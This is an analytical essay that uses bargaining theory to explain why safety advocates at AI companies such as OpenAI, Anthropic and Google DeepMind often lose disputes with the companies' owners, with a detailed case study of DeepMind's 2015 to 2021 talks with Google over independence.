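# Why safety advocates inside AI companies lose bargains with the companies' owners, and what would change the result

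## Who bargains, over what, and how bargaining power is measured

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Many of the people who worry most about AI work for these companies or sit on their boards, and some press their own company for stronger oversight of its AI. A founder, director, manager or employee who does this is a safety advocate. The owner is whoever holds final control of the company: a parent company, controlling shareholders, or the executives and investors who act for them. Anything the owner grants the advocates is a concession.

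Safety advocates can rarely order an owner to do anything, but they can argue, go public or leave. The owner can refuse them, but it may lose people it needs if it refuses outright. Economists call this a bargaining situation, which *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) defines as one where the parties share an interest in cooperating but disagree about the terms. The definition fits well enough, since both sides generally want the company to survive and do good work but differ over how much speed, money and control to give up for safety.

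The dispute continued in late 2026, when more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop altogether. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

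### The parties

Some advocates are founders who sold their company. DeepMind's founders sold theirs to Google in 2014, then spent years negotiating with the parent company for more independence. Others are directors with a legal duty to a mission. At OpenAI the directors of a nonprofit held formal control, and in November 2023 they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Safety staff usually have no formal power, though they know the systems better than almost anyone and can resign.

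Executives are usually the ones who refuse safety advocates' requests. Investors may never meet the advocates, but the company's need for their money limits what executives can concede. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut* (2026), Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. A concession that delays a product makes it harder to ask investors for that patience.

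The same person can be an owner in one dispute and an advocate in the next. DeepMind's founders gave orders to their own staff and petitioned Google. Anthropic is even harder to classify. Stokel-Walker reports that when it listed its shares in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust had the authority to appoint most of the directors. The trustees are therefore a party too. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on this arrangement. Dario Amodei, a founder and the chief executive, has written in favour of pacing AI development, but he still belongs on the owner's side of a dispute with his staff because he has control.

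### What advocates ask for

Most requests are for one of these:

- A say in choosing directors. Anthropic's trust picks four of the company's seven.
- A limit on use. DeepMind's founders obtained a bar on military uses of their technology when they sold to Google.
- A veto over releases. Clear examples are scarce. The nearest is again Anthropic's trust, which can stop company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).
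- Research resources. OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power in 2023, a pledge that Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, investigated.
- Outside audits. OpenAI backed a California bill on independent auditing at the last moment in 2026. Its researchers say they had helped to push the company towards working with lawmakers, as Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports.

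A concession can give away less power than it appears to. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in October 2026, before the listing. The trust had a majority of the seats, but one of its four was vacant, so for the time being it lacked a majority of the votes. The trust had chosen three of the sitting directors and shareholders had chosen the other three, and the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie.

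### What each side needs from the other

AI companies depend on a small pool of researchers. Curi reports that pay packages for the most sought-after reached hundreds of millions of dollars as companies competed to hire them in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

The companies also need public trust because they ask lawmakers and customers to rely on their promises, and a well-known resignation damages that trust. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

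Advocates need things that only the company has. Safety research on the strongest models requires a lot of computing power and access to the models, some of which exist only inside the company. An advocate who quits gives up both, along with a salary and a place in the meetings where executives decide what to release.

A rival's offer of a huge salary therefore gives a researcher excellent leverage over pay. It may give much less leverage over oversight, because the rival may be no more careful than the current employer. The offer still helps if the researcher's departure would hurt the owner, but then the leverage comes from the owner's loss rather than any gain to the researcher.

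### Disagreement payoffs and outside options

Muthoo separates two things that everyday talk groups together as "leverage". A party's disagreement payoff, which he calls its "inside option", is what it gets while the dispute continues without a deal. Its outside option is what it gets by ending the talks and going elsewhere. In his example of a woman selling her house, her disagreement payoff is the pleasure of living there while she haggles, and her outside option is a fixed offer from another buyer. An AI company's disagreement payoff is the value of continuing to sell its products while the advocates stay in their jobs and complain. The advocates' disagreement payoff is the value to them of their jobs and research in the meantime.

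Any increase in a party's disagreement payoff helps that party, so long as neither side has a good outside option. An outside option, by contrast, helps only if it is worth more than what the party would get anyway. Muthoo imagines an employee on £65,001 a year who demands a raise because a rival has offered £65,000. The employer can ignore the threat to leave, since the employee would be worse off in the new job. If the offer were higher than the current salary, the threat would be credible, and the employer would have to match the offer but pay hardly anything above it.

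### The Nash bargaining formula

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) showed how to predict a settlement from positions like these. He assumed two rational bargainers of equal skill, each of whom knows exactly what the other wants, and gave an employer and a labour union as one example. He set three conditions for a reasonable settlement. No other available deal may leave both sides better off. Parties in identical positions must get the same result. If the pair would choose a certain deal from a set of options, they must still choose it when some of the other options are removed. The only settlement that meets all three conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over not cooperating.

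Later economists allowed for unequal bargainers by adding a bargaining weight, the fraction of the gains from a deal that goes to one party. Let S be the total value when the two sides agree. Let x_A and x_O be what the advocates and the owner receive, d_A and d_O their disagreement payoffs, and b the advocates' weight, between 0 and 1. The settlement maximises

(x_A − d_A)^b × (x_O − d_O)^(1 − b), where x_A + x_O = S.

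At the maximum, (1 − b)(x_A − d_A) = b(x_O − d_O). Replacing x_O with S − x_A and solving gives

x_A = d_A + b(S − d_A − d_O).

*Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (Kryskowski and Kryskowski, 2020), a paper on patent licences, interprets the formula as first giving each party its disagreement payoff, then splitting the rest of S between them according to their weights. If the disagreement payoffs add up to more than S, no deal can satisfy both parties.

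Suppose a full agreement is worth 100. While the dispute continues, the advocates get 10 and the owner, whose business runs more or less as usual, gets 60. A deal therefore adds 30, and with equal bargaining weights each side takes 15 of it. The advocates end with 25 and the owner with 75.

Now suppose the owner's position improves, perhaps because a product sells well or the company hires researchers who do not share the advocates' concerns. The owner's disagreement payoff rises to 80, so a deal creates only 10 of new value and the advocates end with 15. They have lost two fifths of their settlement without making any mistake. Better negotiating could not have preserved their earlier settlement, because they would have only 20 even if they captured all of the new value.

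| Situation | d_A | d_O | b | Advocates get | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 60 | 0.5 | 25 | 75 |
| Owner can carry on more easily | 10 | 80 | 0.5 | 15 | 85 |
| Same, but advocates take all the gains | 10 | 80 | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Same, but advocates have less weight | 10 | 80 | 0.3 | 13 | 87 |

An outside option worth 18 to the advocates, such as an offer from elsewhere, changes nothing at the starting point, where they already get 25. After the owner's position improves, it raises what they get from 15 to 18, provided the owner would rather match the offer than lose them.

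*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) gives a reason to expect real people to reach the settlement that Nash derived from abstract conditions. It models two people who take turns making offers and want to settle either because delay hurts them or because the talks might collapse. As that pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's settlement.

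The bargaining weight is the hardest of these quantities to measure. In Muthoo's account, the side that is more patient and less afraid of risk gets the larger share. Kryskowski and Kryskowski average each party's opinion of its own strength and of the other's, but concede that such ratings can be somewhat arbitrary. The formula also treats the weight and the disagreement payoffs as unrelated, though inside a company they probably move together, since an owner who does well without a deal can also wait longer for one. The last row of the table roughly shows the combined effect. The economist Sákovics and a colleague avoid the problem by starting from the conflict that would follow a failure to agree and deriving the settlement from each side's power in that conflict. To explain real disputes, it seems safer to look first at disagreement payoffs and to treat the weight as a name for whatever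 they leave unexplained.

### What the formula leaves out

The simple version assumes that the parties can divide the value of a deal like money. Nash's original theory also covers deals where they can't. In his example, Bill and Jack barter without cash, and Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no other swap gives a larger product of their gains. If they could also pay each other, they would end with equal money profits. Bargains over safety are closer to the barter, because a researcher who wants a release veto cannot easily take half of one plus a bonus. So the 25 and the 15 above indicate the direction of change but not its size.

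Even the barter version of the theory does not fit some people's values. The theory assumes that for any good, middling and bad outcome, a person would accept some gamble between the good and the bad in place of the middling one. An advocate who thinks a model could kill everyone may refuse every such gamble, however small the chance of the bad outcome, and then no offer of money or computing power will change that person's position.

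The formula also covers only two parties. Muthoo sets larger negotiations aside, noting that players may form coalitions and that the crucial question is then who joins with whom. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors and Altman were the two obvious parties, but the staff and investors decided the outcome.

Hidden information is a third gap. A seller who knows her house is sound may fail to sell it to a buyer who suspects it is not, even when a sale would benefit both. In an AI company, executives know the finances and the launch plans, while researchers may know better how bad the test results are and how many colleagues would actually quit. Each side has reason to exaggerate. Muthoo treats strikes as a costly way of finding out who is bluffing, and suggests that a firm could avoid some of them by opening its accounts to the union and giving it seats on the board. By the same reasoning, a board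 seat or an audit right is valuable to safety advocates because it gives them information, even without a vote.

### How to recognise a loss

The formula covers only the deal the parties strike, and the owner may later break that deal. A fair test therefore compares what the advocates asked for, what the owner granted, and what still bound the owner some years later.

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows why all three matter. The company announced the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. Judged by the announcement, this was a large win. But half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it got far less than that through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One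 of them said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. By May 2024, ten months after the announcement, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

Kahn's sources disagree about the cause of the shortage. Five said it grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, in which Sutskever took part. If they are right, the advocates lost a concession when Sutskever, their most senior ally, lost his standing. Another source said the team had faced the shortage from the start, in which case the company had never conceded much.

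Some recent victories also look provisional under this test. In 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised, but that decision does not commit anyone to withholding money the next year. It can also be hard to tell whether staff pressure caused a change. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies said that executives had also adapted to a growing political backlash. If the owner would have acted anyway, the advocates got an outcome they like but did not win a bargain.

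### Which disputes become public

Most of what outsiders know about these bargains comes from leaks, memoirs, resignations and lawsuits. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe a staff success. The people who described the Superalignment team's troubles spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their shares or both.

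These channels reveal quarrels more often than quiet agreements. If a manager privately persuades an executive to delay a launch, nobody resigns or sues. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security, but it is not public whether an advocate had asked for this. The known cases therefore probably make advocates look less successful than they are. Some defeats must be missing too, since people with shares at stake have reason to keep quiet. Nobody can calculate a trustworthy success rate from this record. Comparing the conditions under which advocates won and lost is more promising, though the same gaps affect it.

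An owner may also refuse a demand because it is a bad one. Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to reserve the strongest future models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This is a serious objection, because the company's own use of a model also carries risks. Staff who want training to stop would presumably find the internal-only plan inadequate too, so an owner could not grant all of the advocates' conflicting demands. After Leike resigned from OpenAI, the executives Altman and Brockman set out an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. If they were right about which safety research is most useful, the Superalignment team's chips may have done more good elsewhere, although the company had still promised them to the team.

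## Threatening to leave: DeepMind's talks with Google, 2015 to 2021

DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, spent about six years asking Google for a structure that would keep the most powerful AI out of any single company's control. During the talks they had draft agreements, lawyers, bankers and a billion-dollar pledge from an outside investor. The talks ended in 2021 with an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. Bargaining theory explains a good part of this result, mainly through what each side loses by waiting and how much a credible threat to leave strengthens its position.

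### What waiting costs

Nash's formula doesn't explain the bargaining weight. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled a bargain in which the split depends on how patient each side is. Two parties have something worth 1 to divide. One makes an offer, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, some time passes before the party that refused makes the next offer. They continue until someone accepts.

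A party's discount factor is the share of a deal's value that remains after one round of delay. Advocates with a discount factor of 0.8 lose 20 percent of the remaining value each round, while an owner with a factor of 0.95 loses only 5 percent.

Suppose the owner makes the first offer. Rasmusen (2001) calls Rubinstein's own proof difficult and directs readers to an easier one by John Sutton. The easier argument relies on the fact that the game looks the same every time the owner's turn comes round. Let x be the share the owner keeps whenever it makes the offer, and y the share the advocates keep whenever they do. Advocates who refuse can get y one round later, which is worth 0.8y to them now, so the owner offers them exactly that. For the same reason the advocates, on their turn, offer the owner 0.95x. Therefore

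x = 1 − 0.8y and y = 1 − 0.95x.

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.2 + 0.76x, so x is 0.2 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.83. The advocates get about 0.17.

Making the first offer would not have helped them much, since they would still have got only 0.21. Patience matters far more, because with the owner's discount factor of 0.95 they would have got 0.49 even if the owner had made the first offer.

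This also lets us interpret the bargaining weight. Binmore and colleagues connected games like Rubinstein's to Nash's settlement, and with the discount factors above, the advocates' weight would be about 0.19.

While the talks continue, the company runs under the existing arrangement, which the owner prefers. Delay hurts advocates who expect dangerous AI within a few years, because a safety board is nearly useless if it is set up after the system it should have overseen. Their alarm makes them impatient to settle, so the people most alarmed about AI may strike the worst bargains. Advocates can gain the advantage when the owner is also in a hurry, for example because a rival has just overtaken it and it needs its researchers' full attention.

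In the model, both sides can work out the outcome in advance, so the advocates accept the first offer and nobody haggles. DeepMind's talks with Google lasted six years, which suggests that the parties misjudged each other or that their positions kept changing. The 0.17 shows who gains from delay and roughly why, but not why the talks took so long.

### When an exit changes the deal

If the advocates can respond to any offer by leaving for an alternative, that alternative raises their share only if it is worth more than the 0.17 they already expect. An alternative worth 0.15 changes nothing, while one worth 0.35 raises their share to 0.35 and no further. Economists call this the outside option principle, and it also applies to Muthoo's employee with the rival job offer.

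| Advocates' discount factor | Owner's discount factor | Value of leaving | Advocates get | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | none | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | none | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Economists had often instead treated the outside option as a disagreement payoff in Nash's formula, so that any improvement in it raised the party's share. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two methods. If two equally patient people are dividing £10 and one of them could get £3 elsewhere, the older method gives that person the £3 plus half of the remaining £7, or £6.50. The outside option principle gives £5, because nobody would give up £5 to collect £3. If the offer elsewhere rises to £6, the older method gives £8 and the outside option principle gives £6.

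In the experiment, pairs of people bargained over money with an outside option available. The outside option principle did well against the older method at predicting their deals. This is decent evidence about how people bargain when everyone knows what leaving is worth, but inside an AI company the owner has to guess what it is worth to the advocates, and they may not know either.

The principle also assumes that a party can leave without permission. DeepMind's founders wanted to take their company with them, which required the consent of Google, its owner.

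### A safety board and a first draft, 2015 and 2016

Besides barring military uses, the founders' 2014 deal with Google included a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A 2019 9to5Google article, drawing on a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reported that the parties signed it before the sale and that it limited Google's control over DeepMind's intellectual property.

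Most of what the public knows about the next few years comes from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. It describes a 2015 meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, attended. Both soon backed a new rival, OpenAI, and Mallaby says Hassabis was angry that they had listened to his plans and then used what they heard against him. The board never became a working check on Google.

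That meeting weakened the founders in a way the equations don't capture. They had tried to constrain their owner by bringing in eminent outsiders, and some of them turned out to have plans of their own. Anyone at Google who doubted the value of independent oversight now had a good example to cite.

The founders then sought a board with real power. Their proposal, known as 3-3-3, was for three directors from DeepMind, three from Google and three independents. A majority required five votes, so each side would have needed two of the independents to win. This would have helped the founders a good deal, because they could have tried to persuade two outsiders instead of asking Google for favours. But the dispute would then have shifted to who chose the independents.

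By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract. Term sheets are usually not binding, and it was also unclear who on Google's side could approve the deal. Google had reorganised in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet. Google co-founder Larry Page ran Alphabet, while Sundar Pichai ran Google. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin still held most of the shareholder votes. In Mallaby's account, they understood where AI was heading better than Pichai did, but were too detached from the business to counterbalance his focus on the nearer term. By about 2017 there was considerable tension between Pichai and Hassabis.

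Unclear authority helps an owner even if nobody intends it to. When one executive agrees to something and another later reopens it, the first agreement becomes the advocates' opening bid in a new negotiation. They have revealed what they would concede and may have received nothing in return. Restarting also delays the deal. At the discount factors above, a delay of two rounds reduces its value to 64 percent of the original for the advocates and 90 percent for the owner. The founders would have done better to find out first who at Google had the authority to approve a deal, although they may have had no way to make Google settle that.

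### Hoffman's billion dollars

The founders also planned to raise $5 billion elsewhere, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it despite the quarrel over OpenAI. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Hoffman for a plan to take DeepMind out of Google, and that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to push Google to let it go.

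Few groups of employees have ever had a billion dollars waiting for them, but Hoffman's pledge was for a spin-out, which needed Google's consent. If Google said no, the money could not buy DeepMind. The spin-out was therefore one possible deal with Google rather than an outside option, meaning something DeepMind could do if there was no deal.

To leave on their own, the founders would have had to resign, persuade colleagues to join them, and start again with Hoffman's money. Noncompete and intellectual property terms made this less attractive. A noncompete clause stops someone from working for or founding a rival for a set period, and intellectual property terms determine who keeps the code and the research. The 2014 agreement limited what Google could do with DeepMind's technology, but those limits did not give the founders a licence to take it with them.

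An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such terms can destroy a threat to leave. Suppose a fresh start with the same people and technology would be worth 0.35 to the founders. If they must wait one round before competing, its value falls by a fifth, to 0.28. If they must also leave behind work that accounts for half the value, it falls to 0.14. That is less than the 0.17 they would get by staying, so the option to leave, which would have doubled their share, now adds nothing to it. Google only needed to make leaving slightly worse than the deal on offer.

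DeepMind's need for computing power probably also made leaving less attractive. Hassabis had chosen Google in 2014, over a higher bid from Facebook, largely because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise a lot of money, and Hassabis disliked fundraising. OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent laboratory could raise the money, but nobody could be sure of that in 2016.

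During the talks, Google made an offer that would have split the founders. A group that leaves together is worth much more than its members separately, because staff follow the group and investors back it. If one founder accepts an attractive role inside the parent company, colleagues have a reason to stay, and leaving becomes less valuable for the other two. The owner can then satisfy one founder instead of making the structural concession all three wanted. Such an offer can do damage even if everyone refuses it, because each founder now knows the others could be tempted.

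### An announcement, a redline and $15 billion

In June 2017 the founders told DeepMind's staff about the planned separation. Google sent back the draft agreement with its changes marked, which showed that the two sides were still far apart.

Negotiators sometimes announce a plan early to make it harder for themselves to back down. A union leader who has promised members a certain raise finds it hard to accept less, and the employer knows it. DeepMind's announcement put that kind of pressure mostly on its founders. Their staff now expected independence, and the founders would look weak if they didn't get it, whereas Pichai had promised those employees nothing. A public statement by Google would have helped DeepMind far more, because Google would then have had something to lose by backing out.

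The founders never openly told Google that they would resign if it refused. They had decent reasons not to, since an ultimatum can damage a working relationship and Hassabis had to keep running the laboratory with Google's money during the talks. He may also have thought that Google understood the threat without being told.

But when a threat to leave is vague, the owner has to estimate how likely it is to be carried out. Suppose that leaving is worth 0.35 to the founders, and that Google would be left with nothing if they went. Google can match that value and keep 0.65 for certain, or it can offer the usual 0.17 and keep 0.83 if the founders stay. Refusing to match has the higher expected value whenever the chance that they leave is below about 22 percent. In reality Google would have kept the computers, the code and many of the staff. If those were worth 0.4 to Google, the threshold would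 rise to about 42 percent. Google could easily have put the chance lower than that, because the founders had never said they would go and had good reasons to stay.

The talks continued and led to a second term sheet in 2018, under which Google would provide $15 billion over ten years, three times what the founders had planned to raise. At that average of $1.5 billion a year, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted eight months.

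The size of that offer is puzzling because, under the outside option principle, an owner should offer only slightly more than the other side could get elsewhere. Google may have wanted DeepMind's research enough to pay this much for it under almost any structure. Or it may have been generous because the document wasn't binding. The offer would also have left an independent DeepMind heavily dependent on Google for money, so Google would have kept plenty of influence even without a majority on the board.

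That deal collapsed as well. By then the founders had been negotiating for about three years while running a research laboratory, and they were tired. Rubinstein's paper includes a second version of his model that fits this better than the one with discount factors. Each party loses a fixed amount every round, such as a month of lawyers' fees and attention, whatever the size of the deal. If the owner makes the first offer and loses less per round, it gets everything, even when the difference is tiny. Real talks are never this clear-cut, but a company with a permanent staff of lawyers and dealmakers can clearly keep going for longer than three scientists and managers who would rather be doing other work.

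Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Among other options, DeepMind's leaders had suggested a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. The Journal's sources said the founders thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google had replied that independence made little sense after it had put so much money into the laboratory. An ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

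DeepMind's founders asked for a board that Google could not outvote. They got two term sheets, but neither ended up binding Google to anything.

### Other explanations

Bargaining theory can explain almost any failure after the fact as weak leverage, so it is worth checking whether something else explains the outcome of the talks better.

Suleyman's treatment of his staff may have made DeepMind's bad position worse, but it is hard to see it as the main reason the talks failed. He had pushed hardest of the founders for an ethics and safety board. In 2019 DeepMind put him on leave after staff complained about how he treated them, and he then moved to a job at Google. He later acknowledged that he had driven people too hard. The founders lost their most determined negotiator because of the complaints, and Google could reasonably have hesitated to give more independence to a company whose leaders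 were struggling to manage their own staff. But Google had sent back its redline in 2017, two years before he went on leave, and the talks continued for more than a year after he left DeepMind.

AI's growing value to Google explains more. DeepMind was a research bet in 2014, but by 2021 Google used machine learning throughout its products and would have lost far more by giving up control of a leading laboratory. This fits the theory as a rise in the owner's disagreement payoff, perhaps one large enough that no deal could have satisfied both sides.

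If this were the whole explanation, Google's offers should have become steadily worse, yet in 2018 it was discussing $15 billion. The money may have improved while the terms on control got worse, or Google may never have expected to sign. Either would make the $15 billion consistent with the explanation, but Mallaby's account is only one reconstruction, and such details depend heavily on who was willing to talk to him.

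Google also had legitimate reasons to refuse. It had paid for the laboratory, supplied its computers and covered its losses. The founders wanted to keep most of these benefits while removing the most valuable results from Google's control, and Google, which answered to shareholders, would have needed a strong reason to agree. An independent DeepMind would not necessarily have been safer either, because it would have had to raise money from investors who wanted something in return.

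Hassabis may have been less eager to leave than the effort suggests. Mallaby describes him as torn between pure science and a wish to play the decisive part in the arrival of powerful AI. Google was an excellent place to work as a scientist. An employee who is fairly happy at work has a high disagreement payoff, which helps in bargaining over small things. But it also makes a threat to resign hard to believe, and the founders needed that threat to be credible.

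### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis has since changed his mind about what the founders should have wanted. He now thinks a governance board would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis. He puts more faith in mutual trust with the people who run the company, and in being in the room when they decide.

He has some evidence. His own safety board had disbanded after one meeting. In 2016 DeepMind's health division, which built software for British hospitals, appointed a panel of independent outsiders to examine its work. The panel published annual reports, some of them critical. In 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the team behind the division's main hospital app, and the panel ended. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside advisory council on AI ethics. Employees protested about one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation,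 and Google scrapped the council just over a week later.

These cases show that such bodies are fragile, but neither the health panel nor the council had any legal power over Google, which could dissolve them at will. The founders had wanted the 3-3-3 board in order to avoid that weakness. It was never created, so nobody knows how it would have behaved under pressure. The cases support Hassabis if he means that advisory boards are nearly worthless in a crisis. The broader claim, that formal structures in general do worse than personal trust, needs evidence from boards that had the power to overrule decisions.

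The advisory council is also unusual because opposition from staff ended it. Advocates who want outside oversight care about who provides it too, and an owner can agree to oversight but appoint people the advocates object to.

Staying inside Google did give Hassabis influence. When Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023, he became head of the combined unit. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. So two years after losing the bid for independence, Hassabis ran much more of Google's AI than he would have as head of a separate company. Insiders have also said he worked against projects that might have brought Alphabet revenue. Around 2019 he declined a joint venture that OpenAI proposed, and he later surprised staff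 by giving low priority to a financial trading project.

Google's money also benefited DeepMind. Early in 2026 Hassabis told Axios that his laboratory felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about revenue. OpenAI, by contrast, was testing advertisements and projecting a loss of $14 billion for the year. If commercial pressure makes laboratories careless, a rich parent company may protect safety better than independence would. But rich parents can have commercial ambitions too, and Google wanted products quickly after ChatGPT launched.

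Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind's safety team in June 2026 over a Pentagon contract, has attacked Hassabis's position. He argues that a senior executive faces the same crisis as a board would, but in private and with worse incentives, because the executive owns shares, likes the colleagues on the other side, and has built much of their identity around the company. Turner also points out that Hassabis began to favour trust only after Google had refused him a structure.

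That last point is only weak evidence, because someone who had spent years on term sheets might sensibly conclude from their failure that they were a waste of time. Turner's argument from the record is stronger. Hassabis had his seat at the table in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were not binding. Turner asks what would count as a failure of that seat if this doesn't, given that one of the world's best-known AI scientists held it.

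A defender of Hassabis could argue that outsiders can't see what an insider prevents. Turner accepts that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, and he notes that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. But if outsiders can't observe what an insider achieves, they have only the insider's word for it, and he has obvious reasons to think well of the arrangement. A board that published its objections would at least give outsiders something to check. Hassabis could also have kept his role in Google's decisions while an outside body reported on the results.

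### The seat moves

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu telling staff that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change".

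*The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, presents the change as something they had discussed for a long time. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to focus on the big picture, and that he would keep working closely with Pichai on strategy and advising DeepMind's leaders. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that losing a chief executive without getting a new one also cost the laboratory some of its independence. One called the change a small step in a continuing trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy over its research.

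Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. If Peers is right, much of Hassabis's practical control had moved elsewhere before his title changed, and no formal event had alerted outsiders. That makes the announcement less worrying, but it also casts doubt on the theory that holding the seat secures control. One of the engineers likewise told Nolan that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

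This doesn't prove that Google pushed Hassabis aside. He may have more influence over the questions he cares about now that he has fewer meetings about products. DeepMind was also months late with an important model, and an owner is entitled to change the management of a unit that misses its deadlines. But Hassabis had defended his seat as an alternative to formal structures, and it turned out that he and Pichai could redefine that seat between themselves. Under a 3-3-3 board, the independent directors would at least have had a vote on the change.

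On the same day, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left with several colleagues to found a company, and Google invested in it and became its cloud provider. Dean told the New York Times that outside Google they might make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. His group quickly got what the DeepMind founders had failed to get in six years, partly because it asked for much less. Its members were leaving as individuals, and Google kept Gemini.

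## Why early promises are reopened when power shifts

DeepMind's founders never got their independent board, but in 2014 Google did make them one firm promise, that their technology would not be used for military purposes. Ten years later, Google was selling that technology to armed forces. Since 2014, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all made public promises about safety, and each has dropped, missed or rewritten at least one.

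Early promises are reopened partly because of when they are made. Advocates have the most leverage just before they sell a company, join it or call off a protest, and they often give it up in return for a promise about the future. Economists who study ownership have worked out what happens to the unwritten parts of such a promise, and political scientists who study war have explained why even the written parts may not last.

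### What a contract leaves open

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, is based on the fact that no contract covers every case. Suppose a contract bars the use of a laboratory's AI in weapons, and years later an army asks for help with scheduling its supply flights. The contract doesn't mention supply flights, so somebody has to decide whether to help. Grossman and Hart defined the owner as whoever holds the residual control rights, meaning the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open.

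These rights affect who gains from work that people have already done. Suppose advocates put in effort they value at 4 to build a safety team around a company's own models, and the team adds 6 to the company's value. The work is worth doing, but nobody could describe it well enough in advance to put a price on it, so the two sides bargain over the 6 afterwards. By then the advocates can't recover their effort, and their work is useless without the company's models, so their disagreement payoff is zero. With equal bargaining weights they get 3, which leaves them 1 worse off than if they had done nothing. Economists call this hold-up, and advocates who expect it won't build the team.

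If the advocates owned the models and could get 4 of the 6 without anyone's help, they would receive that 4 plus half of the remaining 2, for a total of 5, which would make the work worthwhile. But ownership also gives the company a reason to invest. Google spent heavily on DeepMind while it held the residual control rights, and it might have bought fewer chips for a laboratory whose best results it could not control. Grossman and Hart therefore thought ownership should go to the party whose investment matters most, which in AI may well be the one paying for the computers.

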